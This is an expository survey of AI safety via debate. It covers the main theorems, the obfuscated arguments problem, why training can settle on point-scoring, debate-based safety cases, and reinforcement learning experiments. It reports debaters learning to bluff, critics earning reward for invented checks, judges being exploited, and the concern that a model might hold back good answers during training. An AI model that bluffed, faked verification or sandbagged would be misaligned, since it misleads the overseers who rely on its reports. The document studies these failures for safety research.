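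The judge must also rule against a debater who has even one point refuted, however good the rest of the case was. Otherwise, a single line of argument wouldn't be evidence about all the others. People may not judge this way. If Bob makes a moving point and a weaker one, a human judge may go on believing him even after Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading. People also tend to accept bad arguments for things they already believe. Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that there must be some level of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities limit debate, but they leave open whether people are above it. They expect optimal debaters to try to influence the judge's biases, which helps if biases are easier to reduce than to inflame.

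### When the judge runs out of patience

The 2018 theorem lets a debate run for as long as the problem needs. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, examine debates in which the judge hears only a limited number of arguments. In their model, both debaters know everything about the world, choose their answers simultaneously, and then take turns arguing. The error of a debate is the distance between the winning answer and the true one. A debate promotes truth if the error is zero whenever the debaters play an equilibrium.

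They prove most of their results for a simplified game called feature debate. The world is a list of features with values between 0 and 1, and the only way to argue is to reveal the value of a feature. The debaters never lie about a value, because the opponent would point out the lie and the judge could check it. Each debater reveals *N* features. The judge starts with correct odds for every possible world, updates them by the rules of probability, and arrives at an estimate *e*. If the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first one's reward is

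|*e* − *a*₂| − |*e* − *a*₁|

and the second one's is the negative of this, so each wants to be closer to the judge's final estimate than the other.

If the true answer depends on *N* features or fewer, the debate promotes truth, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on even one more, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

Kovařík and Carey describe one type of failure as an unfair question, where one side needs a longer argument than the other. In an invented example, a route has ten bridges, all open, and the question is how likely it is that the whole route is passable. The judge initially thinks each bridge is as likely to be closed as open, and will hear four arguments from each side. A debater who wants a high estimate can show that four bridges are open. The other debater reveals features unrelated to the bridges. Six bridges remain unknown, so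 the judge's estimate is (1/2)⁶, or 1/64, which is less than 2%. Every argument in this debate is true, but both debaters do best to predict the judge's estimate and answer 1/64, even though they know the route is passable.

The model gives a more favourable result when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, because the judge can then total their strengths for each side. Strength is measured in log-odds, a scale on which independent evidence adds up. Each debater presents its strongest evidence, and the error comes from what neither had time to present. Suppose ten pieces of strength 1 support the true answer and two pieces of strength 3 support a false one. All the evidence favours the true answer by 10 − 6 = 4, which makes an initially undecided judge 98% confident in it. If each side can present only two pieces, the total is 2 − 6 = −4, and the judge ends up 2% confident in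 the true answer.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest a warning sign that experimenters can check for without knowing the right answer. If a debater does much better by speaking last, the debate is probably far from promoting truth. But the absence of this advantage proves little, because in the bridge example the order of speaking makes no difference and the winning answer is still badly wrong.

Feature debates don't let debaters make broad claims that commit them to further ones, an ability the authors consider critical. In the game with the hidden picture of a cat, for example, each lie required another. The authors also expect such commitments to shorten debates.

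### A flaw that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob can always find the half with the false count because his computing power is unlimited. A real debater may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which part of the argument for it is wrong. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after running debates between people about physics questions.

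Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate obfuscation with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob runs the test and knows that Alice is wrong, but he can't say which interval to look in without factoring the number, so he guesses. Alice doesn't know the factors either, but she doesn't need them to divide that interval into smaller ones, and Bob has to guess again. The debate will almost certainly end on a small interval that contains no factor, so Alice will be right about the last claim.

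The same trick works in ordinary reasoning. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as not, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the conditional is false because F is false, and if A is false, the first assertion is false. Someone who is unsure about A can't tell which assertion to attack. A slightly more elaborate version lets Alice split each assertion again without adding any false ones, so after ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions and only one of them is false.

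Bob can honestly say that there is an error somewhere, but the judge can't treat this as a refutation, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument. In the physics debates, sound arguments were often complicated too, with many steps that all had to hold. Better judges wouldn't solve this, because even a judge who never misjudged a step would still see only steps that looked right.

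The physics debates are better evidence that the problem occurs than that it is common. The questions were deliberately counterintuitive, and debaters who knew the subject thoroughly might have found the flaws.

### Writing the whole argument out

One way to stop Alice hiding a flaw is to make her write down every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this can work when the honest debater has only a polynomial amount of computation, even if the dishonest one has no limit. In a simple version of their protocol, Alice records her complete reasoning, Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

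A more realistic version allows for people who disagree with each other. Alice might be reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leave out a study because she considers its method flawed. She has to state how likely a human rater is to agree, say 3/4. If Bob objects to that step, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if close to three quarters of them agree with her. The number of judgements this takes grows with *K*², where *K* is a constant that limits how far small changes in the raters' opinions can shift the final result. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol as written samples about 20 million judgements to settle one disputed step, so it is a proof of what is possible and not a practical design.

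Alice can no longer use the factoring trick, because a full argument that a huge number has no factors would have to rule out every possible factor, and she couldn't finish writing it. But the requirement also excludes true conclusions whose full justification is too long to write, which were a large part of the PSPACE result's appeal. In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the requirement to making a programmer document why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer in advance any objection a reviewer could raise.

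### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 paper proposes a protocol that returns to examining a small part of a long argument but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover, and Bob is the estimator, who only has to state probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes, and Alice gets a small reward that depends on how probable Bob considers her answer.
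2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She also breaks the claim down into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob states probabilities for the subclaims. He can also say how they are related, for instance that exactly one of them is false.
4. Alice gains if Bob's probabilities for the subclaims conflict with his probability for the main claim in the direction she named, and loses if they conflict in the other direction. The amount is proportional to the size of the conflict, and Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
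5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's estimates, and Alice gains or loses according to how far off he was.

The rewards grow by a fixed factor in each round, so the comparison with human judgement counts for the most.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. In the older protocols, Bob would have had to identify the false subclaim. Here he says that the conclusion is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each therefore has a 90% chance of being true. These numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison between them. She then picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time in ten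 it is false and she loses 0.9, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Now suppose Alice defends a true conclusion with three tests. All three succeeded, and any two would be enough to establish the conclusion. Bob wrongly gives the conclusion a probability of 30%. If he also gives each test a 90% chance of having succeeded, he contradicts himself, because the conclusion must then be at least 85% likely, and Alice gets a reward for having said that 30% was too low. To stay consistent, he has to give at least one test a probability of about 53% or less. Alice chooses that test and argues for it in the same way. Bob can keep this up for a while, but eventually he either contradicts himself or reaches the last round, where a human judges. Because the rewards have been growing, Alice then gains more than she has lost.

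The paper proves both halves of this in general. Let *d* be the depth of the debate and ρ the factor by which the rewards grow. If Alice knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable, in a sense explained below, she can answer honestly and expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. But for any strategy that Alice might use, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward to

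(share of Alice's answers that are correct) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is a small number that Bob can reduce by doing more computation. Alice therefore does best to be right as often as she can. These results concern an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob finds his best reply, the same order as in the search for the proposer that scores highest against its own most damaging critic.

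Brown-Cohen and colleagues say Bob's computing needs are comparable to Alice's, but only in the sense that they grow at a similar rate as problems get larger. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 32,768 when there are five. With three levels and ρ = 4, honest Alice's guaranteed reward is 1/256, so η must be smaller than that, and the bound grows with 1/η².

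### Arguments that survive a little doubt

The proof that honest Alice can win requires her argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be faulty to overturn the majority. Bob can therefore reject the claim outright only by giving some favourable study at least a one in four chance of being faulty, so ρ is 4.

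An argument is much less stable when every part of it has to be right. If a true conclusion depends on all ten of Alice's subclaims, Bob can doubt each one by only 10% and still reject the conclusion completely, as he did when it was false. Here ρ is 10. A larger ρ would accommodate such arguments, but it would also shrink the reward for honesty and increase Bob's work, until the protocol saved nothing over checking the whole argument.

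Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, write that stability is necessary "for usefulness, but not for safety". Without it, the protocol rejects true arguments that can't be distinguished from false ones, but it doesn't reward the false ones. They show that a stable argument exists whenever the truth has enough independent evidence behind it. They don't know how often this is the case, or whether people can reliably tell when pieces of evidence are independent.

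The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error. The corrected version, from July 2026, limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability, whereas the original used probabilities that depended on the other subclaims.

In a 2025 reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Beth Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always thought the hard part was accepting good arguments, since it is easy to reject everything that might be obfuscated, and she did not think the new protocol solved her original examples. She also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with her overall assessment.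 The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

The protocol also needs debaters of similar ability. When another reader asked what happens if Alice can see a flaw that Bob can't, Irving answered that the theory assumes Bob knows what Alice knows. Copies of one model satisfy this more or less automatically, but a stronger Alice could steer the debate to points where Bob can't defend himself. Even with equal debaters, the theorem shows only that the right strategies exist, not that training will find them. Brown-Cohen and Irving said the biggest open question for experiments was how to design a suitable training set-up, and thought the protocol as written might be too restrictive to train with.

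### Does skill in argument lead to truth?

All these results rely on a judge who can be trusted with the last small step. People have long argued informally about whether human judges are that reliable when a very skilled debater is trying to persuade them.

The optimistic case compares debate to Go. A single game between two strong players is evidence about all the other games they might have played, even for a novice who can only count the score. Ordinary human debates are poor evidence about how other debates might have gone, because neither side can foresee most of the possible replies. AI debate is better compared to a debate in which each side consults a large team of experts before every statement. Small mistakes would then be rare, and a judge could reasonably treat one as deliberate.

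Optimists can also cite the psychologists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who hold that human reasoning serves mainly to justify ourselves to other people and to evaluate their justifications. If that is right, reasoning developed among people trying to persuade each other, and it still turned out good enough for science. Debate training might likewise lead towards the truth even if its incentives are somewhat wrong.

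The objection is that people's ability to recognise good arguments has only been tested against arguments from other people. Suppose an argument's persuasiveness is *U* = *V* + *D*, where *V* is its real quality and *D* is the judge's error. Suppose also that *V* and *D* are independent and normally distributed around zero, and that the variance of *D* is ten times that of *V*. An argument with a persuasiveness of 11 then has an average quality of 1 and an average error of 10. It is still better than a typical argument, but nearly all its appeal comes from the judge's mistakes. The harder the search for persuasive arguments, the more extreme the selected arguments become. The search will also favour any subjects or styles on which the judge is less reliable. Early web search engines had this problem when they ranked pages by how often they contained the search term, which worked well until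 page owners began repeating popular words.

This calculation leaves out the opponent. Bob earns his reward by showing the judge that *D* is large, so people may resist more skillful tricks in a debate than they could alone. Judging each step separately, as in checking a proof, would protect them further. But the analogy with Go is weakest here, because a clever statement can change how a judge thinks about everything that follows, while no move in Go can change how the score is counted. If developers have to make people immune to this before debate works, most of their work will have gone into preparing the judges.

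Public discourse is a discouraging comparison, because simple, appealing falsehoods often do better than truths that take pages to explain, and every page gives an opponent more to pick at. These are everyday examples of the unfair questions in Kovařík and Carey's model. But a debate protocol can force debaters to stay with a disputed point until it is settled, which nothing in public life does. People arguing in public also have other motives. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) model debaters who want to discover the truth but lose something by changing their minds, so each has an incentive to leave exploring other views to someone else. Debaters in a zero-sum game don't even share the aim of finding the truth, so any incentive to seek it has to come through the judge.

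Charlie Steiner raised a version of this worry about prover-estimator debate. If people consistently find gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones probable, Alice can choose subclaims that exploit this bias. Irving replied that debate is a faster way of doing a huge evaluation that people could in principle do step by step. If human bias would spoil the slow evaluation, it can spoil the debate too, although some protocols might withstand some kinds of bias. The optimists' theorems are compatible with the sceptics' objection because they assume a judge who is right about small questions, while the sceptics object that a strong enough debater will find small questions the judge gets wrong.

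### Correct answers from insincere debaters

Even where their assumptions hold, the theorems are about which answer wins and don't require the debaters to argue sincerely. In the prime-counting game, if Alice gives the right total, every move Bob can make loses, so optimal play doesn't restrict what he says. He still has to dispute one of her counts, even though he knows both are correct. The completeness result for prover-estimator debate likewise shows that Alice can win honestly, but it doesn't rule out her winning dishonestly.

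Bob's probabilities in that protocol don't have to match his beliefs, either. The proof only requires that Alice can't tell them from the truth. Suppose Bob knows that the seventh of Alice's ten subclaims is the false one, and Alice doesn't. He could give it a probability of zero, or conceal what he knows and give all ten 90%. His average reward is the same either way.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a sincere debater who wins with the right answer can choose among true arguments for purposes unrelated to the question.

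## How the search can stop at point-scoring

The theorems about debate show that good strategies exist and that in some games the correct answer wins. Training has to find those strategies by changing a model a little at a time. When training produces a debater that scores points instead of arguing sincerely, there are three possible explanations, which look similar from the outside.

If a debater can exploit the judge's errors reliably enough, point-scoring is the best strategy, and further training will only produce a more skilled point-scorer. Alternatively, sincere argument may be the best strategy, but training stopped before reaching it. Or training may never settle, so that the debaters' tactics cycle and the final model's behaviour depends on when the run ended.

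A debater that stops at point-scoring when a better strategy exists is stuck at a local optimum, where no small change to its strategy is an improvement. It may need only a different starting point. If the debater scores points because the judge's errors reward it, a better training algorithm makes the problem worse.

### A debater that stops at 60%

Suppose a debater makes substantive arguments a share *x* of the time and uses cheap tactics, such as padding and emphatic language, the rest of the time. Its skill at substantive argument is *s*. Both numbers run from 0 to 1. Cheap tactics win 60% of debates, while substantive argument wins 40% for a debater with no skill and 90% for one with full skill. The debater's win rate is then

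*W* = *x*(0.4 + 0.5*s*) + 0.6(1 − *x*)

The best strategy in this invented game is *x* = *s* = 1, which wins 90% of the time. Gradient ascent, the basic method of training, changes each quantity in proportion to its effect on the win rate:

∂*W*/∂*x* = 0.5*s* − 0.2

∂*W*/∂*s* = 0.5*x*

The first expression is negative when *s* is below 0.4, so an unskilled debater wins less often if it argues more substantively. The second is close to zero when *x* is, because a debater that rarely makes substantive arguments rarely wins or loses by their quality. At *x* = 0 with *s* below 0.4, arguing more substantively lowers the win rate and gaining skill doesn't change it, so the win rate stays at 60%.

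Suppose each training step adds 0.2 times these gradients to *x* and *s*, and keeps both between 0 and 1. A debater that starts at *x* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.2 moves to *x* = 0.03, then to 0.01, and reaches zero on the third step, with its skill still at about 0.21. Its win rate, the only measure that training uses, has risen from 59.5% to 60%.

A debater with the same skill that starts at *x* = 0.5 escapes.

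| Step | Share of substance, *x* | Skill, *s* | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 79% |
| 21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |

This debater also moves away from substance at first, because arguing on substance still loses it debates. But it gets enough practice to raise its skill above 0.4 by the fifth step, and from then on skill and substance reinforce each other. It began with a lower win rate than the other debater, so a developer who chose a starting model by win rate would have picked the one that gets stuck at point-scoring.

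The line *x* + *s* = 0.4 separates the two outcomes. Each step multiplies *x* + *s* − 0.4 by 1.1, so a debater moves further from the line on whichever side it starts. Some practice at substantive argument before the debates begin could therefore change where training ends. Learning skill faster could also change it, but the stuck debater would need to learn skill more than 16 times as fast as it changes its habits.

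Point-scoring wins 60% of debates, so arguing substantively is still the best strategy, but an unskilled debater can get stuck on point-scoring. This holds for any success rate between 40% and 90%. Above 90%, point-scoring would be the best strategy and the judge would be at fault. Below 40%, even an unskilled debater would gain by arguing substantively.

That success rate also depends on the opponent. If the opponent learns to expose padding, point-scoring might win only 45% of the time. The stuck debater can then do better with substantive arguments, which win about 50% of the time at its present skill, so it starts to improve. Self-play can remove a trap this way, but the opponent must first discover how to expose padding, and it may be stuck as well.

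### Tactics that go round in a circle

An opponent can also forget what it has learned. Suppose a proposer can either bluff or argue honestly, and a critic can either check the proposer's quotations or make a general attack. These invented numbers are the proposer's chances of winning.

| | Critic checks quotations | Critic attacks generally |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer bluffs** | 20% | 80% |
| **Proposer is honest** | 60% | 40% |

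If the critic usually checks, the proposer does better by being honest. Once the proposer is honest, checking wastes the critic's turn, so the critic switches to general attacks. Bluffing then becomes worthwhile again, and eventually so does checking. In equilibrium, the proposer bluffs a quarter of the time and the critic checks half the time, which gives each a 50% chance of winning.

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, studied games like this in which each player adjusts the parameters of a function, such as a neural network, that determines how often the player uses each option. They proved that with two options each and infinitely small training steps, the players generally circle the equilibrium forever. Their average behaviour over time matches the equilibrium, so the proposer here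 would bluff a quarter of the time on average. But a version saved at one moment might hardly ever bluff, and one saved later might bluff constantly. Steps of ordinary size don't bring the players closer to the equilibrium, at least for one common family of functions, and can push them further from it.

Their work concerned generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to detect it. Real debates also have far more than two options. Cycling isn't inevitable either. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) shows that adding a regularisation term, an extra penalty in the objective, can make training converge to the equilibrium of a game of this type.

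### Why a zero-sum game seems to have no traps

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that debaters could get stuck at all. If debates have a maximum length, there is a finite, though enormous, number of complete strategies, each of which specifies a reply to everything the opponent might say. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of them. If the first debater plays mixture μ and the second plays ν, the first one's average score is

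*u*(μ, ν) = Σ μ(*i*) ν(*j*) *u*(*i*, *j*)

where the sum runs over every pair of complete strategies. With ν fixed, this is linear in μ. Suppose some strategy, however unlike the present one, would score *g* more against ν than μ does. A debater that moves a tiny probability ε from its present mixture to that strategy gains ε*g*, which is more than zero. So whenever a better strategy exists anywhere, some small change is an improvement. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, use this argument to show that in a finite zero-sum game over mixed strategies, every local equilibrium is a global one.

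The debater stuck at 60% only seems to contradict this argument, because training can't make the change that the argument requires. If the debater could hand 1% of its debates to a fully skilled substantive debater, its win rate would rise to 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 60.3%. But training has no such debater to use. It can only make the present model argue substantively 1% of the time, with its current skill, which lowers the win rate to 59.9%. The trap comes from the way the model's parameters produce its behaviour, since *x* and *s* depend on each other.

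Flokas and colleagues proved that parameters can cause traps even in very simple games. They constructed functions whose local optima stop training at strategies that aren't an equilibrium of the underlying game, and this happens from a whole region of starting points. The proof shows that such traps are possible, but not how common they are in the networks people train.

A better strategy can also be hard to find even when it is known to exist. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) shows that an approximate equilibrium in mixed strategies can be found by solving a larger problem, but that problem must be solved globally, which is still difficult. Because computing the best reply to an opponent is usually intractable, Oliehoek and colleagues propose aiming for a resource-bounded equilibrium, a pair of mixed strategies that neither player can improve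 on with the search its computing resources allow. Their method keeps earlier strategies in a growing collection, which guards against forgetting, and adds new ones that beat the current mixture. With this method, more computing power can lead to a better solution, whereas with ordinary gradient training it may not be enough to escape a local equilibrium.

Self-play in debate usually trains one set of weights to play both roles, so an update that helps one role can hurt the other. Suppose a small increase in vehemence makes the critic win three more debates in a hundred and the proposer one fewer. The combined update then makes both more vehement, and the proposer gets worse at its job. Training can also stop where the two effects cancel, although each role would do better if it could change alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges that roles with shared weights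 may interfere with each other's learning, but separate weights would have doubled the memory needed.

Penalties, such as the one for drifting from the original model, can also create a trap or move the optimum. In the worked example, skilled substantive argument has a win rate 30 percentage points higher than point-scoring. If becoming that skilled adds more than 0.3 in penalties, point-scoring has the higher total score, and training may favour it even with no valley in between. A word limit can have a similar effect on a particular argument when explaining a subtle error takes more words than the limit allows.

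### Arguments that never turn up in training

We have assumed so far that training can calculate the effect of every small change. In practice, it estimates these effects from sampled debates, and a rare argument may not appear in any of them.

Suppose a proposer's solution contains a slip that doesn't affect the final answer, and the critic points it out. The sincere reply is to admit the slip and show that the answer still holds. If the proposer admits the slip once in 20 attempts, and manages to repair the argument in one out of 50 of those, it gives the full reply once in 1,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning commonly compares a small group of responses to the same prompt. The chance that a group of eight contains the full reply is

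1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8%

In the other 99.2% of groups, the algorithm reinforces whichever of the inferior replies did best. If training returned to this prompt five times, the full reply would have only about a 4% chance of appearing at least once. It would take 693 attempts, or 87 groups, to have an even chance of seeing it.

The two halves of the sincere reply, an admission and a repair, only help together, as was true of substance and skill. Admissions without a repair turn up fifty times as often as admissions with one. If judges punish the unrepaired ones, the debater learns to stop admitting mistakes long before it learns that an admission with a repair would have won.

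Training can't reward an argument it never samples, but it can make that argument more likely by rewarding a related one, because the same weights produce the debater's replies to every question. A proposer that learns to admit and repair mistakes in easy problems, where repairs are common, may do the same in hard ones. This is probably the main way training can overcome the sampling limit, but point-scoring tactics also generalise across questions, often more easily.

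### Why cheap tactics pay first

The size of the training signal also depends on how often a tactic appears. In a simple model in which every response *a* has its own adjustable parameter, the average push towards that response is proportional to

π(*a*) × (*J*(*a*) − *V*)

where π(*a*) is the probability of the response, *J*(*a*) is its average score and *V* is the debater's overall average. If half of a critic's responses are longer than usual and they score 0.05 above the average, the product is 0.025. If one in 1,000 contains a decisive counterexample that scores 0.5 above the average, the product is 0.0005. The push towards length is fifty times as strong, although the counterexample is ten times as valuable when it appears.

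If a judge favours length or vehemence, training can reinforce those traits from the first batch, because sampled responses always differ in length and tone. The debater can learn them without understanding the question. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge's preference for long critiques upset the balance between the debaters so quickly that the experimenters had to impose a word limit on the critic. They now think that exploiting the judge is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless the protocol restrains the debaters.

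Judges can reward an invented check as much as a real one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in most of the failed decisions it examined, the judge either accepted the proposer's framing of the problem or treated claims and supplied examples as verification. If a critic writes that it ran the program on a small case and got the wrong output, and the judge doesn't repeat the test, the critic earns the same reward whether or not it ran the program. The paper recommends rewarding critics for checks that someone could show to be false, rather than for disagreement in general.

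*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that even trained human judges anchor on early information, show hindsight bias and make statistical errors, and that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Human judges chose the true one 57.6% of the time, a clear improvement on 41.3% before the debate. But the false side still won more than two in five debates without any debate training, so a debater that argues without regard for truth can already win fairly often.

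Speaking last also helps a debater win. In the same study, both debaters spoke simultaneously because earlier experiments suggested that judges favor the second speaker when debaters take turns. When a proposer-critic debate ends with the critique, the proposer can't answer any false claims in it, so the judge has to catch them alone. Giving the proposer a final reply helps only once the proposer has learned to use it, and it also gives the proposer the advantage of speaking last.

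The critic's reward also encourages point-scoring, because the critic earns it only when the judge rejects the answer, even if the answer is correct. At its best, the proposer in the DeepMind experiment got about 75% of answers right, so at that point the critic would have lost about three quarters of its debates if the judge had always ruled correctly. As the proposer improves, more of the critic's training comes from debates it can win only by misleading the judge.

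### Telling the three failures apart

All three failures can produce a flat training curve, so an experimenter can't tell from the curve alone which one has occurred. They can learn more by building a skilled sincere debater with the help of human experts or known correct answers, putting it into the same game, and then continuing to train it under the usual rewards.

| | Skilled sincere debater enters the game | Training continues from that debater | Saved versions play one another |
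|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge's errors make point-scoring best** | It loses to point-scorers | It drifts into point-scoring | Later versions keep their gains |
| **Training stopped short** | It wins | It stays sincere | Later versions keep their gains |
| **Training cycles** | It beats some versions and loses to others | It drifts away and may come back | Versions beat one another in a circle |

If a sincere debater keeps winning after its opponents have had time to adapt, training missed a better strategy. A loss is less informative, because the judge may be at fault or the debater may not be skilled enough. In the worked example, substantive argument at a skill of 0.3 wins only 55% of debates, compared with 60% for point-scoring. An experimenter who tested a debater of that skill would wrongly blame the judge for a failure of the search.

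Continuing to train the sincere debater helps show whether the search got stuck at point-scoring or the reward favors it. In the worked example, a debater that starts at *x* = *s* = 1 stays there, but if point-scoring tactics won 95% of debates, it would immediately start to abandon substance. Real training adds noise and penalties, so an experimenter would want to see the same result in several runs before drawing conclusions.

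In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the experimenters matched each proposer and critic with opponents from earlier and later in training, about 5% of the run away. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for the first 40%, after which neither improved consistently and no clear cycles appeared. This is some evidence against a fast cycle, in which each version should keep beating the opponents from just before it. Noise between neighbouring versions could still hide a slow cycle.

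The same experimenters gave the critic fixed solutions and labels marking which were correct. When they rewarded it for classifying the solutions, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the right verdict, whether by attacking the solution or supporting it, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. Since the critic could learn to tell right from wrong, its slow progress at persuasion points to the judge as part of the problem, although a limited run can't show whether sincere argument would eventually have won.

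### What a safety case would require of training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. In this sketch, the developer must demonstrate convergence.

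The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues requires training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain more than a small amount by switching to any other policy, however different. The debater stuck at 60% would not meet this condition, because it could gain 30 percentage points. The gain is averaged over all debates, so a debater can meet the condition and still make a poor move in some of them. Buhl and colleagues separately claim that a system at such an equilibrium gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. This limit on errors does not apply if training stops at a local equilibrium. They also define honesty as giving correct answers, so even a complete safety case of this kind would leave open whether the debaters argue sincerely.

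They divide the requirement into three parts. The first is that a pair of models with realistic computing power can reach an approximate global equilibrium, which would be shown by a proof. The second is that training has settled at a local equilibrium, and their evidence would be diminishing returns from further training and outputs that look reasonable. They offer the least support for the third part, that this local equilibrium is approximately global.

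Equilibria are easy to compute in games where one player commits to a strategy first, if the game is small enough to write out as a table. This offers some hope, but debate is too large to write out that way. A model may also have learned something from many examples that it can't lay out as a deductive argument, or can only lay out as an impractically long one. Buhl and colleagues guess that the main obstacle would be a model that deliberately held back good answers during training, but they call this ranking mostly a hunch. They list the ordinary local optimum as another possible failure and say they have no good evidence against it.

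Pfau explains in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that existing convergence proofs don't cover the training of current models. The proofs show that gradient descent converges efficiently on convex problems, which have no local optima apart from the global one, but training these models isn't a convex problem. He suggests perturbing a model's weights to see whether performance that looks settled on a training curve is also robust. The result would depend on the size of the perturbation. In the worked example, the stuck debater returns to pure point-scoring after any perturbation that leaves *x* below about 0.19, so it would appear robust in a test that used only small perturbations.

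The sketch needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't missing much reward from strategies they haven't tried. Together with evidence that training has settled, the guarantee would support the conclusion that training settled at a global equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to obtain a robust guarantee and call its absence a major gap.

UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of its research agenda, proposes some partial tests, including best-of-n selection with a trusted model to estimate how much reward more exploration should find. An argument that appears on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000, compared with 0.8% in a group of eight. If the best response in the large sample wins far more often than the trained debater does, training has missed something. If it doesn't,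 an even rarer argument may still exist, so the test gives only a lower bound on the reward available.

Another proposal is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, the opponent has found no major weakness in its play. But the opponent learns by the same kind of search, so it may be stuck for the same reasons. Both tests can establish something close to the resource-bounded equilibrium of Oliehoek and colleagues, in which neither player can find an improvement with the search available to it.

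An exploration guarantee is also only as useful as the reward is accurate. Buhl and colleagues note that more exploration doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes if the reward function is bad, and they rely on a separate argument that human judgements are good enough. If rhetorical tricks won 95% of debates, a search that explored every strategy would settle on pure point-scoring, and the guarantee would still hold because no other strategy would earn a higher reward.

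## What debaters learned in reinforcement learning experiments

By late 2026, researchers had begun to train debaters with reinforcement learning and to read what the debaters wrote at different stages. Two experiments used mathematics problems, where the experimenter can check every final answer against a key that the judge never sees. In both, the proposers got more answers right and the critics learned to bluff. In an attempt at prover-estimator debate that used reading comprehension questions, the debaters hardly changed.

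### A critic that turned on every answer

Wells, Velja and colleagues, in an experiment that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* treats as concurrent work, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. The questions came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a dataset of competition problems. They compared four ways of training:

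- The proposer works alone and earns a reward when its final answer matches the key. They expected this to be the ceiling.
- The proposer works alone and earns a reward when the judge accepts its answer. This is consultancy, which they expected to be the floor. The consultant chose its own answer here, whereas the consultants at New York University had to defend a wrong one half the time.
- The critic attacks the proposal once before the judge decides.
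- The critic attacks, the proposer replies, and the critic makes a final statement.

Each training step ran 512 debates, eight on each of 64 questions. The algorithm compared each proposer's score with the average for the eight proposers on the same question, and did the same separately for the critics. A run of 100 steps cost about $250.

With the Llama judge, accuracy on questions outside the training set rose in all four conditions, and both forms of debate ended up between the floor and the ceiling. When Qwen3-30B-A3B itself was the judge, it could classify nearly all the solutions correctly from the start, and the four conditions gave similar results.

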